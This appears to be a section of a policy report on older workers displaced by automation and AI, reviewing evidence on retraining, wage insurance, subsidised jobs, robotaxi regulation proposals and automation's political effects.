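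The places at risk also differ by occupation. Exposed office jobs with low adaptive capacity make up 3.4 percent of employment in San Francisco, below the 3.9 percent average for American metropolitan areas. The highest shares, up to 6.9 percent, are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. The differences are modest, since nine in ten areas fall between 3.1 and 5.2 percent. Robotaxis are far more geographically concentrated and pose little immediate risk to drivers in Laramie.

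Automation probably hurts some workers in an occupation more than others, so knowing who holds the jobs isn't enough to tell which groups lose most. The switch to dial telephones, for example, hurt older operators more than younger ones. Economists could test for such differences among drivers with the kind of tax records that Abraham and colleagues used to study Uber, because those records include age, sex, race and birthplace.

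Immigrants may also lose more of their pension than other drivers. Social Security averages 35 years of earnings, and someone who arrived in the United States at 45 can have at most 22 by age 67, so each year of driving replaces a zero. Social Security counts 92.35 percent of a self-employed person's profit, so a year with $24,000 in profit adds about $53 to the monthly average that determines the benefit. At that income level, each dollar added to the average raises the benefit by 90 cents, so losing a year of driving lowers it by about $47 a month for life.

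## Does retraining work for older workers?

Retraining can raise an older person's pay, but people close to retirement often stop working before the extra pay covers the cost of the course. A year-long course makes sense for many 45-year-olds but few 60-year-olds. Near retirement, the courses worth taking are mostly those that are short or free, or that lead to a job for someone who would otherwise have none. The main American evaluations either average all ages together or count everyone over 35 as older, so little of the evidence is about people of 60.

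### How long a course takes to pay off

Suppose a course costs $10,000, a trainee gives up $15,000 in earnings while she takes it, and she earns $3,000 a year more afterwards. Without interest, she would recover the total cost of $25,000 in a little over eight years. At 3 percent interest, it would take about 9.7 years, which is the value of N for which $3,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻ᴺ) ÷ 0.03 equals $25,000.

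Someone who finishes the course at 45 and works until 67 gets the raise for 22 years. Those raises are worth about $47,800 in today's money, nearly twice what she spent. Someone who finishes at 60 gets seven years of raises, worth $18,700, and ends up about $6,300 worse off. She would need a raise of $4,000 a year to break even, compared with less than $1,600 for the 45-year-old.

Workers recover the cost of retraining sooner if public funding covers the fees or if they are already unemployed. If a government programme pays the fees, the 60-year-old has only $15,000 of lost earnings to recover, which takes five and a half years. If she is out of work and would have remained so during the course, she loses no earnings and recovers the $10,000 fee in about three and a half years. The gain is largest if the course gets her a job she would not otherwise have had. The half-pay bridge job in the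 earlier example paid $24,000 a year, so she would recover the $10,000 fee in five months. She could also wait longer to claim Social Security.

A course is much less likely to restore the wage an older worker earned in a career job. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) starts from research showing that ordinary schooling returns about 7 percent a year on its cost. At that rate, raising someone's pay by $5,000 a year takes an investment of just over $70,000, including lost earnings. A 60-year-old who made that investment would get back at most $35,000 in extra pay by age 67. Public programmes have typically spent $1,300 to $3,000 per person, so even a well-run one can't be expected to raise pay by more than a few percent.

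### Community college courses in Washington State

Older workers have fewer years left to earn back the cost of a course, so retraining is worthwhile only for those who expect a large raise. If people decide on this basis, fewer older workers should enrol, and those who do should gain more per year than younger trainees.

In *Should we teach old dogs new tricks?*, Jacobson and colleagues tested both predictions on about 65,000 people who lost jobs in Washington State between 1990 and 1994. They matched 14 years of earnings records to the records of 25 community colleges and compared people who took courses around the time they lost their jobs with displaced workers who did not. They counted anyone aged 35 or over as older, and their older trainees averaged about 43.

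Older people were less likely to enrol. After adjusting for schooling, industry and previous pay, the economists found that men in their late 30s were 6 percentage points more likely to enrol than men aged 55 to 60, and men in their early 20s were 23 points more likely. Among women, the gaps were 8 and 26 points.

Jacobson and colleagues found that a year of courses raised older men's earnings by about 7 percent and older women's by about 10 percent, similar to the gains for younger trainees. For a woman who has gone from a $48,000 job to one that pays $24,000, a 10 percent gain is $2,400 a year, or a tenth of what she lost.

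The subject people studied made a large difference. A year of quantitative courses, whether vocational or academic, raised older men's earnings by about 10 percent and older women's by more. A year of less quantitative courses raised earnings by only 3 to 5 percent. Among displaced workers of all ages, about half of the men's credits and nearly two-thirds of the women's were in those less quantitative subjects.

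Older trainees' earnings also fell more during full-time study, by 75 percent compared with 60 percent for younger trainees. Some of the older trainees would have been out of work anyway, so the economists counted only half of their drop in earnings as a cost of training in their cost-benefit analysis.

| Value of a year of courses for each dollar spent | To the trainee | To society |
|---|---|---|
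| Men under 35 | $3.88 | $2.04 |
| Men 35 and over | $2.27 | $1.34 |
| Women under 35 | $4.52 | $2.04 |
| Women 35 and over | $3.05 | $1.49 |
| Men, if the gains last seven years | $0.94 | $0.56 |
| Women, if the gains last seven years | $1.27 | $0.62 |

*The first four rows are estimates by Jacobson and colleagues, who assumed that trainees aged 35 and over would work for another 22 years. The last two rows keep their other assumptions, including 4 percent interest, but stop the gains after seven years.*

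Courses are worth less to society than to the trainee because taxpayers cover most of the fees. By this rough calculation, a 60-year-old man would about break even on a year at college and a 60-year-old woman would come out slightly ahead, but society would lose around 40 cents of every dollar spent.

The estimates could be too high, because people who expect the most from a course are the most likely to take one. Jacobson and colleagues warn that larger subsidies would draw in people with less to gain. The estimates could also be too low, because they cover only people who went on working in the state. If a course kept a 58-year-old from retiring, the estimates would miss that benefit, which could be the most valuable one for someone her age.

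### A randomised trial of federal job training

A randomised trial avoids the problem of trainees selecting themselves. The research firm Mathematica ran one for the US Department of Labor in 28 local areas, under the Workforce Investment Act, which then governed federal job training. It randomly assigned more than 35,000 job seekers, most of whom joined in 2012, to three groups. One group could use only the basic services open to everyone at public job centres, another could also get individual help from staff, and the third could get both and apply for funded training.

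People who could apply for training earned no more over the next 30 months than those offered only staff help, according to Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*. But the trial was a weak test of training. Half of the people who could get funded training took a course, and so did 41 percent of those who could not, using other funding or their own money. If training raised a trainee's earnings by $3,000 a year, that nine-point gap in enrolment would raise the group's average by only $270, which is hard to detect. In *National Experimental Evaluation of Adult and Dislocated Worker Programs*, Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) call the evidence on training inconclusive but think it suggests that training was not effective.

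One reason is that only 41 percent of the people with access to paid training who studied for a particular occupation found a job in it. Individual help from staff did better, raising earnings by about $7,100 over 30 months according to surveys, or by $3,300 over three years according to official records.

The trial is a poor guide to how older career workers would fare. Mathematica reported separate results for people who had been laid off, but not for older people. About a quarter of the job seekers had not worked in the previous five years, and 77 percent had no education beyond high school.

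### Training pays off slowly

The trial may also have ended too soon. The typical trainee finished about eight months after joining, which left nearly two years for any gain to appear in the surveys and nearly two and a half in the official earnings records. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combined 857 estimates from 207 studies of training, job-search help and subsidised jobs, about half of them from German-speaking and Nordic countries. On average, the programmes raised the share of participants in work by 1.6 percentage points in the first year after the programme ended, 5.4 points in the second and 8.7 points after that.

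When the economists followed the same programmes over time, they found that training accounted for most of the growth in the programmes' effects. Trainees often stop looking for work while they study, so they start out behind people who kept looking, but later overtake them. Job-search help had about the same effect early on as later.

Retraining suits older people badly when its benefits come slowly. If a course doesn't raise someone's chance of working until the third year after it ends, a person who finishes at 62 has to wait until 64 or 65 to benefit. Card and colleagues also found that programmes had smaller average effects on older workers and young people than on those in between.

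### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the longest-running American attempt to retrain displaced workers, began in 1962 and closed to new applicants in 2022. It gave people who lost their jobs to imports longer unemployment benefits and free training, and later offered wage insurance to those over 50. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reviews the program's evaluations, which reached opposite conclusions.

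In a 2012 evaluation, Mathematica found that after four years participants had almost caught up with similar unemployed people who had not joined, but had not made up what they lost while training. Including the cost of the services, society lost an average of $53,802 per participant. The evaluators cautioned that the study coincided with the Great Recession, that four years may have been too short, and that participants may have differed from the comparison group in ways they couldn't measure.

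The economist Benjamin Hyman got around the last problem. Government investigators decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified, and some approved far more applications than others from the same industry. It was largely chance whether a case went to a lenient investigator or a strict one, so any later difference between the two sets of workers probably comes from the programme. Hyman applied this method to 20 years of earnings records in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*

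In a study Leibenluft describes, trainees earned about $50,000 more over ten years, even though they gave up roughly $10,000 while studying. The yearly gain shrank over time, but only in states where training courses were short. Shrinking gains matter less to older people, who would not be working in the later years. If the $50,000 were spread evenly, someone with seven working years left would collect $35,000 of it. She would collect more than that because the gains were larger at first.

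This is the most encouraging result for older trainees, but it holds only if they gained as much as everyone else, because Hyman's $50,000 is an average for all ages. Participants were also more likely to change industry and move to places with better job prospects. Pizzinelli and Tavares found that older men change industry less often, so they may have gained less.

In the mid-2000s, when Chinese imports were eliminating up to 2 million US jobs, fewer than 50,000 people a year entered the programme's training. Some may have enrolled more for the income than for the training, since people had to train or obtain a waiver to receive the longer benefits.

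### Retraining people whose jobs are exposed to AI

In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York report, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1.6 million periods of federally funded training from 2012 to 2023, comparing trainees with similar people who had received only job-search help. Workers from AI-exposed occupations benefited considerably from training, but gained about 25 percent less than workers from less exposed ones. Exposed workers who trained for another AI-intensive occupation gained 29 percent less than those who took more general courses.

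In a newer version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the earnings gain for people from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 a quarter in 2022–24. In the payback calculation, that cuts the time needed to recover the $25,000 outlay from seven years to just over two. A 60-year-old who gained as much as recent trainees would be ahead before she turned 63.

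These estimates may not be a reliable guide to what older workers would gain today, because they average all ages. People who choose a course may also be more determined than people who only look for work, even if their records look similar. In the earlier version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues traced the gains to the years when employers were shortest of staff, and hiring has since slowed. But Card and colleagues found that programmes tend to work better in recessions, possibly because trainees then miss fewer job offers while they study, so it is hard to say how a weaker job market would affect the gains.

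Most of the recent gains came from moving to occupations less exposed to AI. For older office workers, these may be too physically demanding, like the cleaning and care jobs discussed earlier. Some may also be less secure than their exposure scores suggest. The scores don't account for self-driving vehicles, so a payroll clerk who became a truck driver would count as having moved to less exposed work. In Mathematica's trial, people who could get paid training were more likely than others to choose truck-driving courses.

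### Why older people might gain less

Older people may gain less from retraining because they have few working years left, because fewer of them enrol or finish, or because employers are reluctant to hire them afterwards. Cheaper and shorter courses would help those with short remaining careers, and better recruitment or support would help more of them enrol and finish, but neither would make employers more willing to hire them.

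Older workers have fewer working years left, so a course returns less over their lifetime, but this does not explain why fewer older trainees find work. Card and colleagues mostly measured whether people had jobs one, two or three years after a programme, when most 60-year-olds could still be working. Retirement can explain part of the weaker result only if older trainees stop working soon after the programme.

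In the Washington records, age groups differed mainly in how likely they were to enrol. Once enrolled, people aged 55 to 60 were about as likely as younger students to complete at least one course. But among students who completed a course, men aged 55 to 60 earned about 8 fewer credits than men in their late 30s, and women about 11 fewer. Low enrolment limits how many older people benefit, but it can't explain why those who do train gain less.

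It is harder to establish why so few older workers enrol. Jacobson and colleagues point out that enrolment would fall with age in the same way if older people expected smaller raises, had less time to enjoy them or were less suited to new work in ways the records don't show. Many may also dislike the idea of going back to a classroom. Lack of information seems to be only a small part of the reason. In a 1996 experiment, researchers posted details of training opportunities to people with recent work experience, and enrolment did not rise. However, displaced aerospace and timber workers, whose unions and former employers told them about training, enrolled more than others.

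Programmes may also have steered older people away from training. *Older Workers* (2003), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the GAO, found that federal programmes mainly gave older people subsidised jobs and help with job searches. It concluded that changing how the government measured programmes' performance could improve older people's access to other services. An agency judged on its clients' later earnings has little reason to train someone who wants to work 20 hours a week until 67.

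The evidence that employers' reluctance to hire older workers makes retraining less effective is indirect. In Neumark, Burn and Button's experiment, older women got fewer callbacks than younger women with comparable résumés, so a new certificate may help them less. But the training evaluations record only who found work, not whom employers turned down. Reluctant employers could explain the smaller effects for older workers in Card and colleagues' review, but so could poor health or slower learning.

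Older trainees in the Washington study gained about as much as younger ones, which makes slower learning a less likely explanation. But those trainees had chosen to enrol, and the study left out people who did not go on working, including any whom nobody would hire. In about two-thirds of Card and colleagues' estimates, the participants came from the unemployment insurance system, where offices typically assign people to programmes and make attendance a condition of benefits. Older people may therefore do better on courses they choose than on courses they have to take. Researchers could test whether employers value retraining in older applicants by sending out applications from fictitious 60-year-olds, half with a recent certificate and half without, and comparing the callbacks.

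### Courses with a job at the end

Many trainees never work in the occupation they studied. One remedy is sector-based training, in which a college or agency plans courses with a group of local employers who need staff. The 2014 law that replaced the Workforce Investment Act requires local agencies to form such partnerships.

Mathematica's trial could not show how well on-the-job training works for people an employer has already picked, who are the trainees surest of a job. The trial excluded them because local staff feared that refusing them would damage relations with the employers, according to the technical supplement to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*.

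In 1984 and 1985, the Texas Worker Readjustment Demonstration randomly offered displaced workers help that included classroom courses in Houston and subsidised on-the-job training in El Paso. Earnings rose by nearly 34 percent among women, who were more likely to be in El Paso, and by about 8 percent among men, who were more likely to be in Houston. Only the women's gain was statistically significant. Jacobson and colleagues note that half of the women and 62 percent of the men received only job-search help, so the gains can't all be due to training. Nobody followed the workers long enough to see whether the gains lasted.

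Roughly half of the Texas participants were aged 35 to 54, so the programme reached people in mid-career, but the workers most likely to need a bridge job are slightly older than that.

On-the-job training can also recover its cost quickly, because trainees earn wages while they learn and so avoid most of the $15,000 in lost earnings. Training that cost $3,000 and led to a raise of $3,000 a year would pay for itself in about a year, even for a 62-year-old. The worker would first have to find an employer willing to take her on, which is harder than the training for many people that age.

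## What helps older workers besides retraining?

Wage insurance has the strongest evidence. It temporarily replaces part of the pay that displaced workers lose when they take a lower-paid job. In the United States, it got people aged about 50 back to work roughly three months sooner and seems to have saved the government more than it cost. But the United States no longer offers it, it never covered contract drivers, and it pays nothing to people who can't find a job. Subsidised jobs help those people, though only tens of thousands a year get one. Disability benefits and early pensions protect income but lead some people to stop working.

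### How wage insurance worked

In 2002, Congress added a wage insurance pilot to Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for people who lost jobs to imports, and a permanent version followed in 2009. Only workers aged 50 and over could claim it, because its designers expected training to help them less. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) also reports smaller gains at older ages, based on federal training records.

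For up to two years, the government paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 in total. According to the California Employment Development Department, the new job had to pay less than $50,000 a year and be full-time, or at least 20 hours a week if the worker was also in full-time approved training. The two years began when the worker found a job or when ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first. In most states those benefits lasted 26 weeks, so someone who took 18 months to find work could get payments for only one year.

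Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, give the example of a worker who goes from a $50,000 job to one that pays $40,000. Half the gap is $5,000 a year, so the worker collects the full $10,000 over two years. The woman in the earlier example, whose pay fell further, from $48,000 to $24,000, would be due $12,000 a year and would reach the $10,000 cap in ten months. She would get nothing if she earned her $24,000 by working half the week at her old hourly rate, because she would have to work full-time, at about $11.50 an hour, to qualify.

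Most recipients had smaller losses than hers. More than 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021, and the average total was about $5,600.

### Comparing workers on either side of 50

Workers who lost a job just after turning 50 could claim wage insurance, while those a year or two younger could get only the programme's training and longer unemployment benefits. The two groups are alike in most other ways, so a sudden change in employment at 50 should reflect the insurance's effect. Hyman, Kovak and Leive looked for that change in the employment records of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms that had applied for trade assistance.

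The rules for disability benefits also ease at 50, which draws some people out of work. To account for this, the economists compared workers from firms whose applications the government had approved with workers from rejected firms, who faced the same disability rules but couldn't claim wage insurance. Two years after the job loss, the employment rate among workers from approved firms was 8.8 percentage points higher just above 50 than just below it. Among workers from rejected firms, the rate was 7.7 points lower just above 50. The economists' preferred estimate of the insurance's effect is the difference between these two gaps, about 16 points.

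Nearly half of that estimate depends on the assumption that the approved workers would otherwise have behaved like the rejected ones. Evidence from age 55, when the disability rules ease again but access to wage insurance stays the same, suggests that they would have. Employment among approved workers fell at that age by about as much as it had among rejected workers at 50.

Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but this effect faded to zero after four years. By then they had earned $18,260 more, not counting the insurance payments, or 27 percent more than the $68,630 earned by workers just too young to qualify. The main earnings estimate covers firms whose workers were likely to use the scheme. Estimates using other sets of firms range from about $12,000 to $22,000.

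About two-thirds of the gain came from people spending more time in work. The insurance shortened the average first spell without a job from about six quarters to five, but about 80 percent of people eventually found a job with or without it. It did not push people into worse-paid jobs, even though it paid more when wages were lower. Job offers tend to get worse the longer someone is out of work, so finding a job sooner seems to have offset people's greater willingness to accept low pay.

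These results are for people of about 50, who were 12 years from a Social Security pension. A 60-year-old who can claim one in two years might respond less. Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, an earlier study of Virginia, that wage insurance and training might have similar long-run effects. That would favour insurance for older people, because its benefits come early.

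### Did it pay for itself?

Hyman and colleagues calculate that wage insurance saved the government about $10,800 per eligible worker over four years. Slightly more than half of the savings came from lower unemployment benefits and the rest from extra income tax. The payments and their administration cost roughly $3,100 per eligible worker. Savings still exceeded costs when the economists left out the rejected firms and used the smaller effect among approved workers.

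A wider scheme might not save as much on unemployment benefits. People who lost jobs to imports could draw benefits for up to three years if they trained, so the government saved money for each quarter they were back in work. It would save less when someone whose benefits had stopped after 26 weeks went back to work. Even so, the extra tax revenue alone came to about $5,000, more than the scheme cost.

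Fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment claims were eligible for wage insurance, and employers didn't know who they were. If a national scheme covered every displaced worker over 50, employers might offer lower wages and leave the government to make up part of the difference.

### The end of the American scheme, and experience abroad

Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped taking new petitions in 2022, two years before the main evidence for its wage insurance appeared. The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Income for Older Workers* lists training and help with distant job searches and moving costs as still available to workers who qualified earlier, but it does not list wage insurance.

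Germany offered displaced workers aged 50 or older who took lower-paid jobs half of their lost pay in the first year and 30 percent in the second. They had to apply before starting the new job. When researchers told eligible people about the scheme, awareness rose but few additional people claimed the money, and the estimated effect on employment was too imprecise to be useful. Earlier German evaluations found very little effect. Job placement agencies did little to promote the scheme, and workers had trouble getting approval for jobs outside collective wage agreements.

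Canada tested a more generous payment, 75 percent of lost pay for two years, on randomly chosen workers in five cities. To qualify, they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. The effects were modest. The American pilot had the same deadline, and few people used the program. After 2009, when the deadline no longer applied, more than 40 percent of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than 26 weeks. A deadline meant to speed up the job search can therefore exclude many of the people the scheme is for.

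### Subsidised part-time jobs

The Senior Community Service Employment Program pays unemployed people aged 55 and over to work and train at nonprofits and government offices. According to the newsletter Market Briefs, participants work about 20 hours a week at the minimum wage, and their incomes can't exceed 125 percent of the federal poverty line. At the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, they would earn about $7,500 a year, less than a third of what the $24,000 bridge job pays.

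The programme served more than 42,000 people in 2023. Its budget was $405 million in both 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Community Service Employment for Older Americans*. That is about $9,600 for each person served in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Senior Job Training Funds Cut Ahead of Benefit Work Mandates* reports that only about one in four participants had a job two quarters after leaving.

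That is a poor record for a training programme, but the figure has no comparison group, and many participants would probably not have found work on their own. It is also the wrong measure for some of them. A 64-year-old who keeps a subsidised post until she can claim a full pension and then retires has used it as a bridge job, but she will count as a failure. Some participants also need the work hours to keep Medicaid and food assistance.

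The programme's funding has become unreliable. In 2025 the Labor Department delayed funding for the year beginning in July, and participants lost their shifts, according to Deseret News. Representative Sykes wrote to the administration that the delay affected 271 people in northeast Ohio and tens of thousands nationwide. The administration requested no money for 2026, but Congress kept the programme, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2026). Its annual budget is now about $395 million. In April 2026 the administration again proposed ending it, from fiscal 2027, according to the Miami Herald. The Senate passed a bill in July that would protect it, but the House still has to act, according to the National Council on Aging (NCOA).

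### Benefits that lead out of work

Many older people stop working after a layoff even without a special scheme, and disability benefits add to these exits. Social Security's disability rules ease at 50 and again at 55 because officials assume older applicants will find it harder to switch to different work. Employment fell 7.7 points among workers from rejected firms, which gives an idea of how strongly displaced people respond. Some of them were too ill to work and needed the money. Others could probably have done a light job, but applicants have to keep their earnings low while they wait for a decision, which makes it harder to return to work. Norway let some people on disability benefits keep part of the payment when they went back to work, and the extra tax they paid more than covered the cost.

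Longer unemployment benefits give people time to find a more suitable job. In Argentina, more generous benefits led to better-paid new jobs, and the effect was about three times as strong among workers aged 45 and over, according to *The welfare effects of unemployment insurance in Argentina* (2022). The older group was small, so the estimate is uncertain. Benefits that last until a pension starts can instead draw people out of work, as Finland's did.

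An early pension gives people even more reason to stop working if it isn't reduced. Suppose Congress let displaced workers claim their full Social Security benefit at 62. The woman in the earlier example would get $2,000 a month instead of $1,400, or $165,600 more by age 85. Her pension would match her pay from the bridge job, so if she had to stop working to get it, she would have no financial reason to keep the job. The change would not help her between 59 and 62, when her income is lowest.

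### Proposals for drivers and office workers

In May 2026, Charles Allen, who chairs the Washington, D.C. council's transport committee, introduced a bill to let robotaxi companies operate in the city for a charge of 15 cents a mile. Half of the money would have paid for public transport and half for educating and retraining taxi and ride-hailing drivers, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Companies objected to the charge, while unions and drivers raised concerns about safety and about job losses among the city's roughly 35,000 gig workers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In its *Testimony on Washington DCs Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act*, the Institute for Progress asked the council to tax trips with human drivers in the same way and to simplify the help for displaced drivers.

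Allen's revised bill in November halved the charge to 7.5 cents (Rogers, 2026, *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). For only three years, it would have set aside a quarter of the revenue, after costs, to retrain displaced drivers for jobs in the robotaxi industry. The committee voted the bill down on November 12 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

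The fund would have been small. The revised bill allowed at most 800 robotaxis in the city. If each drove about 200 miles a day, as Waymo's cars in California seem to, the charge would have raised $4.4 million a year, and the drivers' share would have been $1.1 million. That is about $31 for each of the city's gig workers, or enough to send 110 of them on a $10,000 course. The 800 cars could give as many rides as about 2,700 people who each drive 25 hours a week. The fund might have increased public support, but it would have retrained only a small fraction of those drivers, and for depot jobs that many people in their sixties would find too physically demanding.

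Other proposals would keep a person in the car. Minneapolis considered requiring a safety monitor in each robotaxi, paid at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). Streetsblog reports that two New York legislators want a human driver at the wheel of every taxi. A monitor's job would suit many older drivers because it involves sitting and needs little training. But robotaxi companies expect to undercut human drivers by not paying a driver, so a rule like this would probably keep most robotaxis out. That would protect drivers while the rule lasted, but passengers would miss out on cheaper rides.

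Federal proposals mostly concern AI in general. Between March 2025 and March 2026, members of Congress introduced six bills on AI and jobs, mainly to collect data and support training, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*. Later plans are more ambitious and would tax AI companies. Senator Schatz is drafting a tax on their revenue to fund public jobs and retraining with a living stipend, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). A House bill would tax major AI companies at a rate that rises with unemployment and spend the money on jobs in construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to Fortune (2026).

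Help tied to the unemployment rate would miss much of the harm to older workers. Schatz's second bill would require a government-wide response when unemployment stays above 5.5 percent for two quarters. But a 61-year-old who gives up looking for work isn't counted as unemployed, and neither is a driver whose trips have fallen by a third, so unemployment could stay below the threshold while both kinds of loss grew.

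### Would contractors qualify?

Most of this help requires either a layoff or a new job with an employer, and a ride-hailing driver has neither.

| Help | What a claimant must have | Could a driver who is losing trips claim it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance (closed) | A job lost to imports and a lower-paid one with an employer | No |
| Unemployment insurance | A lost job with an employer, in most cases | No, except under a temporary extension in 2020 |
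| Subsidised jobs for over-55s | A low income and no work | Only after giving up driving |
| Disability benefits | A serious health condition and enough past contributions | Only if too ill to work |
| Early Social Security | Age 62 and enough past contributions | Yes, at a reduced rate |
| Revised D.C. fund (rejected) | Work as a ride-hailing driver lost to robotaxis | Yes, but only for retraining |

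The wage insurance rules would also have excluded a displaced office worker who became a contract driver. The Pennsylvania Office of Unemployment Compensation's *Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance 2015 (RTAA)* required full-time work for one or more employers, and a contractor has no employer.

In 2020, Congress temporarily extended unemployment benefits to the self-employed and gig workers, as the Washington Center for Equitable Growth notes. Opponents of repeating this cite widespread fraud, as in the New York Post opinion piece *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (2026). Fraud is hard to prevent because no employer can confirm that a contractor lost work involuntarily. Replacing half of any fall in a driver's income would also reward people for driving less.

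A city could avoid this problem by basing payments on its drivers' average hourly pay. If that average fell from $20 to $18.50, someone who drove 1,200 hours the year before would get half of the $1,800 loss, or $900, whether or not she kept driving. She couldn't raise her payment by cutting her hours, and the apps already have the records. But hourly pay recovers once enough drivers quit, so payments would shrink even though the lost work hadn't come back. People who would have started driving after a layoff, and now can't, would get nothing from this or any of the other schemes.

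### When the bridge jobs themselves disappear

Wage insurance helps more when automation lowers pay than when it removes jobs. If a low-barrier job that paid $24,000 now pays $20,000, someone who used to earn $48,000 is due an extra $2,000 a year in benefits, up to the cap. She gets no benefits if employers stop hiring for that job and she can't find other work.

The American results came from people finding work sooner, but about a fifth of those near 50 found none in four years, with or without the insurance. The effect was about as large in counties with high unemployment as in those with low unemployment, so wage insurance can work in a weak job market. But the study followed people who lost jobs between 2009 and 2013, when shops, call centres and taxi firms still needed newcomers. If several of those employers cut hiring at once, insured workers may mostly get jobs that other applicants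 would have had. In the earlier example of a town with 100 vacancies and 200 applicants, insuring the 50 former clerks would help some of them get hired faster, but the town would still have only 100 vacancies.

The two-year limit is also short for someone waiting for a pension. Paying the woman in the example half of her lost wages from 59 would cost $36,000 until 62, or $96,000 until 67. The savings Hyman, Kovak and Leive measured, about $10,800 per eligible worker, would not cover such payments if most eligible workers received them.

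A second job loss would leave her with a lower wage to insure. If automation ended her $24,000 bridge job and she moved to a part-time shop job that paid $15,000, insurance covering half the gap would pay her $4,500 a year, even though she would be earning $33,000 less than in her career job. If she found no job, she would have to rely on a subsidised post, disability benefits or an early pension once her unemployment benefits ran out.

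## Does this pattern of loss reduce political tolerance for AI?

Automation has moved some votes towards anti-establishment candidates and parties, mostly on the right, but there is little sign that those voters wanted to stop automation itself. Robotaxis have met more direct resistance. In 2026, organised drivers helped to keep them out of Massachusetts, and Uber has sided with unions to slow their spread elsewhere. The arguments have mostly been about pay, safety and jobs in general, with little mention of age or the loss of a fallback job.

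### Robots and the 2016 American election

Economists can use records of which industries installed robots, and when, to check whether the places most affected voted differently. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) did this for 3,108 American counties in *Political machinery*. They estimated how many robots per 1,000 workers each local labour market gained between 2011 and 2015 from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry added nationwide. For example, if a fifth of an area's workers made cars and car makers added ten robots per 1,000 workers, the car industry would add two per 1,000 to the area's total. They compared these estimates with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016.

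That share rose by 5.9 points in the average county. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots gained about 1.3 points more than a county at the 25th percentile. But the more exposed counties also had less-educated populations and higher unemployment, which could explain the difference. When the economists compared only counties in the same state and adjusted for many such factors, including the age mix of the workforce and competition from Chinese imports, the gap shrank to about 0.4 points.

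A local slump could also have led to both robot adoption and Trump votes. To address this, Frey and colleagues predicted each area's exposure from its industries in 1980, which raised the gap to about 0.9 points. When they also replaced American robot purchases with European ones, the estimate in the strictest comparison became five times as large, but its margin of error was too wide for the result to be informative.

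The economists then calculated that if robots had barely spread in the years before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and the presidency by 278 electoral votes to 260. This conclusion is fragile because it relies on the 0.9-point estimate and has Clinton winning Pennsylvania by only about one vote in 10,000. With the 0.4-point estimate, she would have gained only Michigan, and Trump would have won by 290 to 248.

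The study compares places, so it can't show who changed their vote. A displaced 58-year-old welder may have switched parties, or his neighbours may have switched because the town was declining. Petrova and colleagues' finding that Trump did better where career values fell has the same limitation.

### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, used survey data on individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which occupations each person would probably have had before robots spread, given their skills, background and region. To measure each person's vulnerability, they combined these estimates with how easily machines could do the work in each occupation and how fast the country was installing robots.

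This method suits research on bridge jobs because it doesn't depend on a person's current job. A former assembly worker who now drives a taxi still counts as exposed to factory robots. A study based on current jobs would count him as a driver and could miss the effect of his earlier loss.

People at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th percentile, according to a summary by Bocconi University, where the researchers work. That is a large difference, because average support for these parties was only about 5 percent. But even if support in the more exposed group was 7 or 8 percent, more than nine in ten of them voted for other parties.

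The gap between the most and least exposed people was just over 3 points in Lombardy in 2006 and 6.5 points in northern France in 2002, where robots affected some workers much more than others. Exposed people also viewed their finances more negatively, were less likely to have a permanent contract and were less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

Anelli and colleagues found that the link persisted after they adjusted for hostility to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing status. This adjustment could hide part of automation's effect if losing good jobs makes people more hostile to immigrants and that hostility then leads them to the radical right.

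Office workers may react similarly. *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* found that highly educated people's party preferences also changed when they felt vulnerable to technology, and linked this to support for right-wing populist parties. AI affects many more highly educated people than factory robots did.

### Whom people blame

People who vote for an anti-establishment party are not necessarily voting against automation. If people blamed automation for their losses, telling them more about it should make them more willing to limit it or prepare for it. Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, tested this in three experiments. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people who saw evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs still opposed immigration and trade as much as before. They also became no more supportive of policies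 to prepare workers for new technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), a research centre at Harvard.

Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, argues from a survey experiment that people respond to the threat of automation by favouring policies against outsiders, which they hope will improve jobs and wages at home. This may be because most Americans like technology even when they worry about their jobs. It is also easier to picture how a border wall or a tariff might protect a job than how a limit on software might, and a limit on software would affect products that the same voters enjoy using.

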